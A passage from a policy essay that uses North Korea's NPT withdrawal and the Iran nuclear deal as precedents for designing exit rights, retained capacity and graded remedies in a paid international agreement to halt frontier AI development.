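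North Korea had won those benefits partly by threatening to leave the treaty. The threat was believable because the country had a working reactor and fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. A country with neither could have made the same threat, but it would probably have received little in return.

When that bargain collapsed, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving after all. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also argued that it had served 89 days of notice in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments rejected this argument, and some still consider North Korea bound by the treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

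Whether the withdrawal was legally valid made little practical difference, because North Korea had kept its reactor and fuel rods throughout the freeze and could make plutonium either way. It has since built dozens of warheads, and has faced heavy sanctions and deep isolation as a result. This is a discouraging precedent for other states, because a government that had already been breaking the rules could use an exit clause meant for emergencies to argue that it was free to leave the treaty.

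### The Iran deal, where the payer left

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. It sent about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage. On 16 January 2016 the UN Security Council ended the sanctions in its earlier resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

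In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and restored American sanctions. Inspectors had found that Iran was within the deal's main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. No law prevented him from withdrawing, because his predecessor had treated the deal as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty.

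The other governments stayed in the agreement, but they could not replace what Iran lost. Its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under one million, because buyers and banks feared American penalties more than they valued Iranian trade. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle payments outside the American banking system, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Iran's lasting resentment that compliance had not brought the promised benefits. The case matters to a renouncing state because one government's exit removed most of the value of the others' promises.

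Iran waited about a year before responding. From July 2019 inspectors found it exceeding one limit after another, and in February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring the deal required. It relied on paragraph 36, which lets a participant stop meeting some or all of its commitments if a complaint goes unresolved. Iran could act quickly because it had stored its centrifuges instead of destroying them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb fell from more than a year to about three or four months.

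The pressure did not bring back the benefits. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022, and Iran kept enriching. By June 2025 it had over 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Cooper (2025), then British foreign secretary, saw no credible civilian justification for this stockpile. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June.

Each side also claimed that the other had broken the deal first. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions. The remaining participants replied that a country outside the deal had no right to use the deal's penalties, and the attempt failed. When Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in September 2025, China, Russia and Iran objected that the European governments had stopped meeting their own commitments and had skipped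 the deal's dispute procedure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the argument was still continuing in the Security Council in September 2026.

By then the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again, on 28 February 2026, after indirect talks failed, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). A two-week ceasefire began on 7 April, and Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. They then had 60 days, which could be extended, to agree on final terms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not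 in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*.

Fighting resumed, and by late August there were no talks. By November the two governments were quietly negotiating again, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Iran was also considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had done. Its parliament was discussing withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A body of senior clerics called a review of the question an "unavoidable necessity", though the supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

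Iran had a written right to stop complying and the capacity to use it, yet it got neither the promised benefits nor safety. It is an imperfect example of a renouncing state, because it had hidden nuclear facilities before the deal and its enemies had reasons to attack it that were unrelated to unpaid benefits.

### How much capacity is useful

The political scientist Tristan Volpe offers an explanation in *Leveraging Latency* (2023). Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb without having built one. Volpe argues that a state bargaining with this ability must convince others that it will go ahead if they refuse its demands and stop if they agree. Bargaining therefore works best when the state has enough technology to make the threat convincing but is not so close to a bomb that others doubt it will ever turn back.

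North Korea in 1993 was probably near that middle range. Iran in 2025 was probably past it, and at least two governments had come to see attacking as better than paying. Even after the bombing, it is highly likely that Iran could still return quickly to the threshold of a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *E3, US Needs A More Effective Diplomatic Strategy for Iran Post-Snapback*.

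AI capacity would lose its bargaining value much faster than nuclear capacity does, because an AI model designed in 2030 might matter very little in 2034. A bomb of a 1945 design still frightens people, and North Korea's reactor could still make plutonium when it restarted after eight years idle.

Suppose a state is level with the laboratory when it closes its programme at the end of 2030, and the payments stop at the end of 2033. The state leaves the agreement at once and takes twelve months to rebuild. At the end of 2034 it is back where it was in 2030, and the laboratory is four years ahead. A twelve-month notice period that forbade rebuilding would make that gap five years. Even with the four-year gap, a state that advances one and a half times as fast as the laboratory gains only six months a year and catches up at the end of 2042. If the laboratory uses its own AI to speed up its research,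 the state may never catch up.

Rebuilding accounts for only one of the four years. A state that could reopen its programme overnight would still be three years behind, so it should focus more on the expertise it would lose and the advances it would miss than on how quickly it could restart. The following invented estimates show how different kinds of retained capacity might change the gap.

| What the state keeps | Time to resume | Gap when it resumes | Main weakness |
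|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 4 years | The threat is barely believable |
| Chips under seal | 6 months, to hire and train staff | 3.5 years | The chips age |
| Research staff who follow published work, gaining a year's progress | 12 months, to build a site | 3 years | They may leave, and they lose practice |
| A smaller programme that stays two years behind the laboratory | 3 months, to expand | 2.25 years | It is the most dangerous to leave open |

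Chips are the easiest to count and seal, but they age, so the agreement would have to let the state replace old ones. A neutral country could hold the chips and be required to return some of them after a default. Staff cost less to keep but are harder to inspect. They could work on safety or narrow medical systems, but Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances general AI, so the staff's skills would fall behind the frontier.

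Letting the state keep a smaller programme protects it best, because its people keep learning. This is close to Stafford and Trager's reason for preferring shared knowledge to cash. In the earlier worked example, payments stopped being worthwhile once the state's chance of catching up fell below 4%. If a smaller programme kept that chance at 5%, the paying side would have reason to keep paying.

The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests what "smaller" might mean. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about four times the limit. A state held to that limit would probably fall more than two years behind a laboratory with no limit.

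### The danger to the halt

Exit rights and retained capacity also threaten the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Every programme kept ready to restart would shorten those delays. If ten states each had a 1% chance a year of leaving, the chance that at least one left within ten years would be about 63%, and the first exit would give the others a reason to follow.

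A limit on computing power also becomes weaker with time, because better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing. A small programme that was harmless in 2031 might not be in 2040. A state that restarts a dangerous programme because promised benefits did not arrive also endangers its own people and every other state that kept to the agreement.

I would not expect any drafting to remove this conflict, and neither should a negotiator.

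Refusing all exit rights is also risky. States that doubt the promise may stay out of the agreement, or sign it and keep a secret programme. Finke similarly argues that signatories left with too little freedom are more likely to violate an agreement.

The agreement could limit this danger by allowing exit only after an independent auditor certifies that a payment is missing. A new government could not then leave just because it disliked the agreement, and a state could not use a trade dispute as an excuse. But this rule would favour the paying side, because the renouncing state would have no lawful exit if the laboratory became reckless or an outsider began racing to build frontier AI, unless the agreement listed those events too. The rule would also depend on the auditor's honesty, and the halt would still be at risk whenever the paying side missed a payment.

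The agreement could also require an unpaid state to suspend some of its duties before it withdraws. Suspended duties come back into force when the money arrives, whereas a state that has left must negotiate its return. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the limits on warheads but stopped the inspections that could have confirmed this. An unpaid state should instead keep inspectors in place and relax some of its limits. The drawback is that suspending first delays the state's exit, and each month of suspension lets the laboratory move further ahead and gives the paying side longer to prepare sanctions or sabotage.

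The earlier sample clause is blunt because it would free the state from all its duties 90 days after a missed payment, however small the debt. A graded version might read:

| Days after the auditor certifies the shortfall | What the unpaid state may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lodge a formal protest and charge interest |
| 90 | Rehire researchers and bring home a quarter of its chips, still under seal |
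| 180 | Train models up to a fixed limit, with inspectors present |
| 360 | Withdraw and resume frontier training |

Full payment with interest would reverse any of the first three steps within 30 days. The paying side would have several chances to pay before anyone trained a dangerous model, and a clerical error could not end the halt.

Graded remedies can be disputed, as Iran found when it increased its pressure in steps and its opponents treated each step as a new violation instead of a lawful response to their own. A schedule agreed in advance, with an auditor to determine who defaulted first, should reduce that problem. The side providing the benefits could still decide to tolerate the early steps. Researchers would also keep what they had learned in the meantime, even after the chips were resealed.

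The final step therefore has to be believable, which requires that the state could and would restart a programme the agreement calls dangerous. Negotiators who find that risk unacceptable will need a penalty that hurts the side providing the benefits without any new AI training, such as the power to block a tenth of the laboratory's chips. The renouncing state should insist that this power is working before it gives up its capacity to restart.
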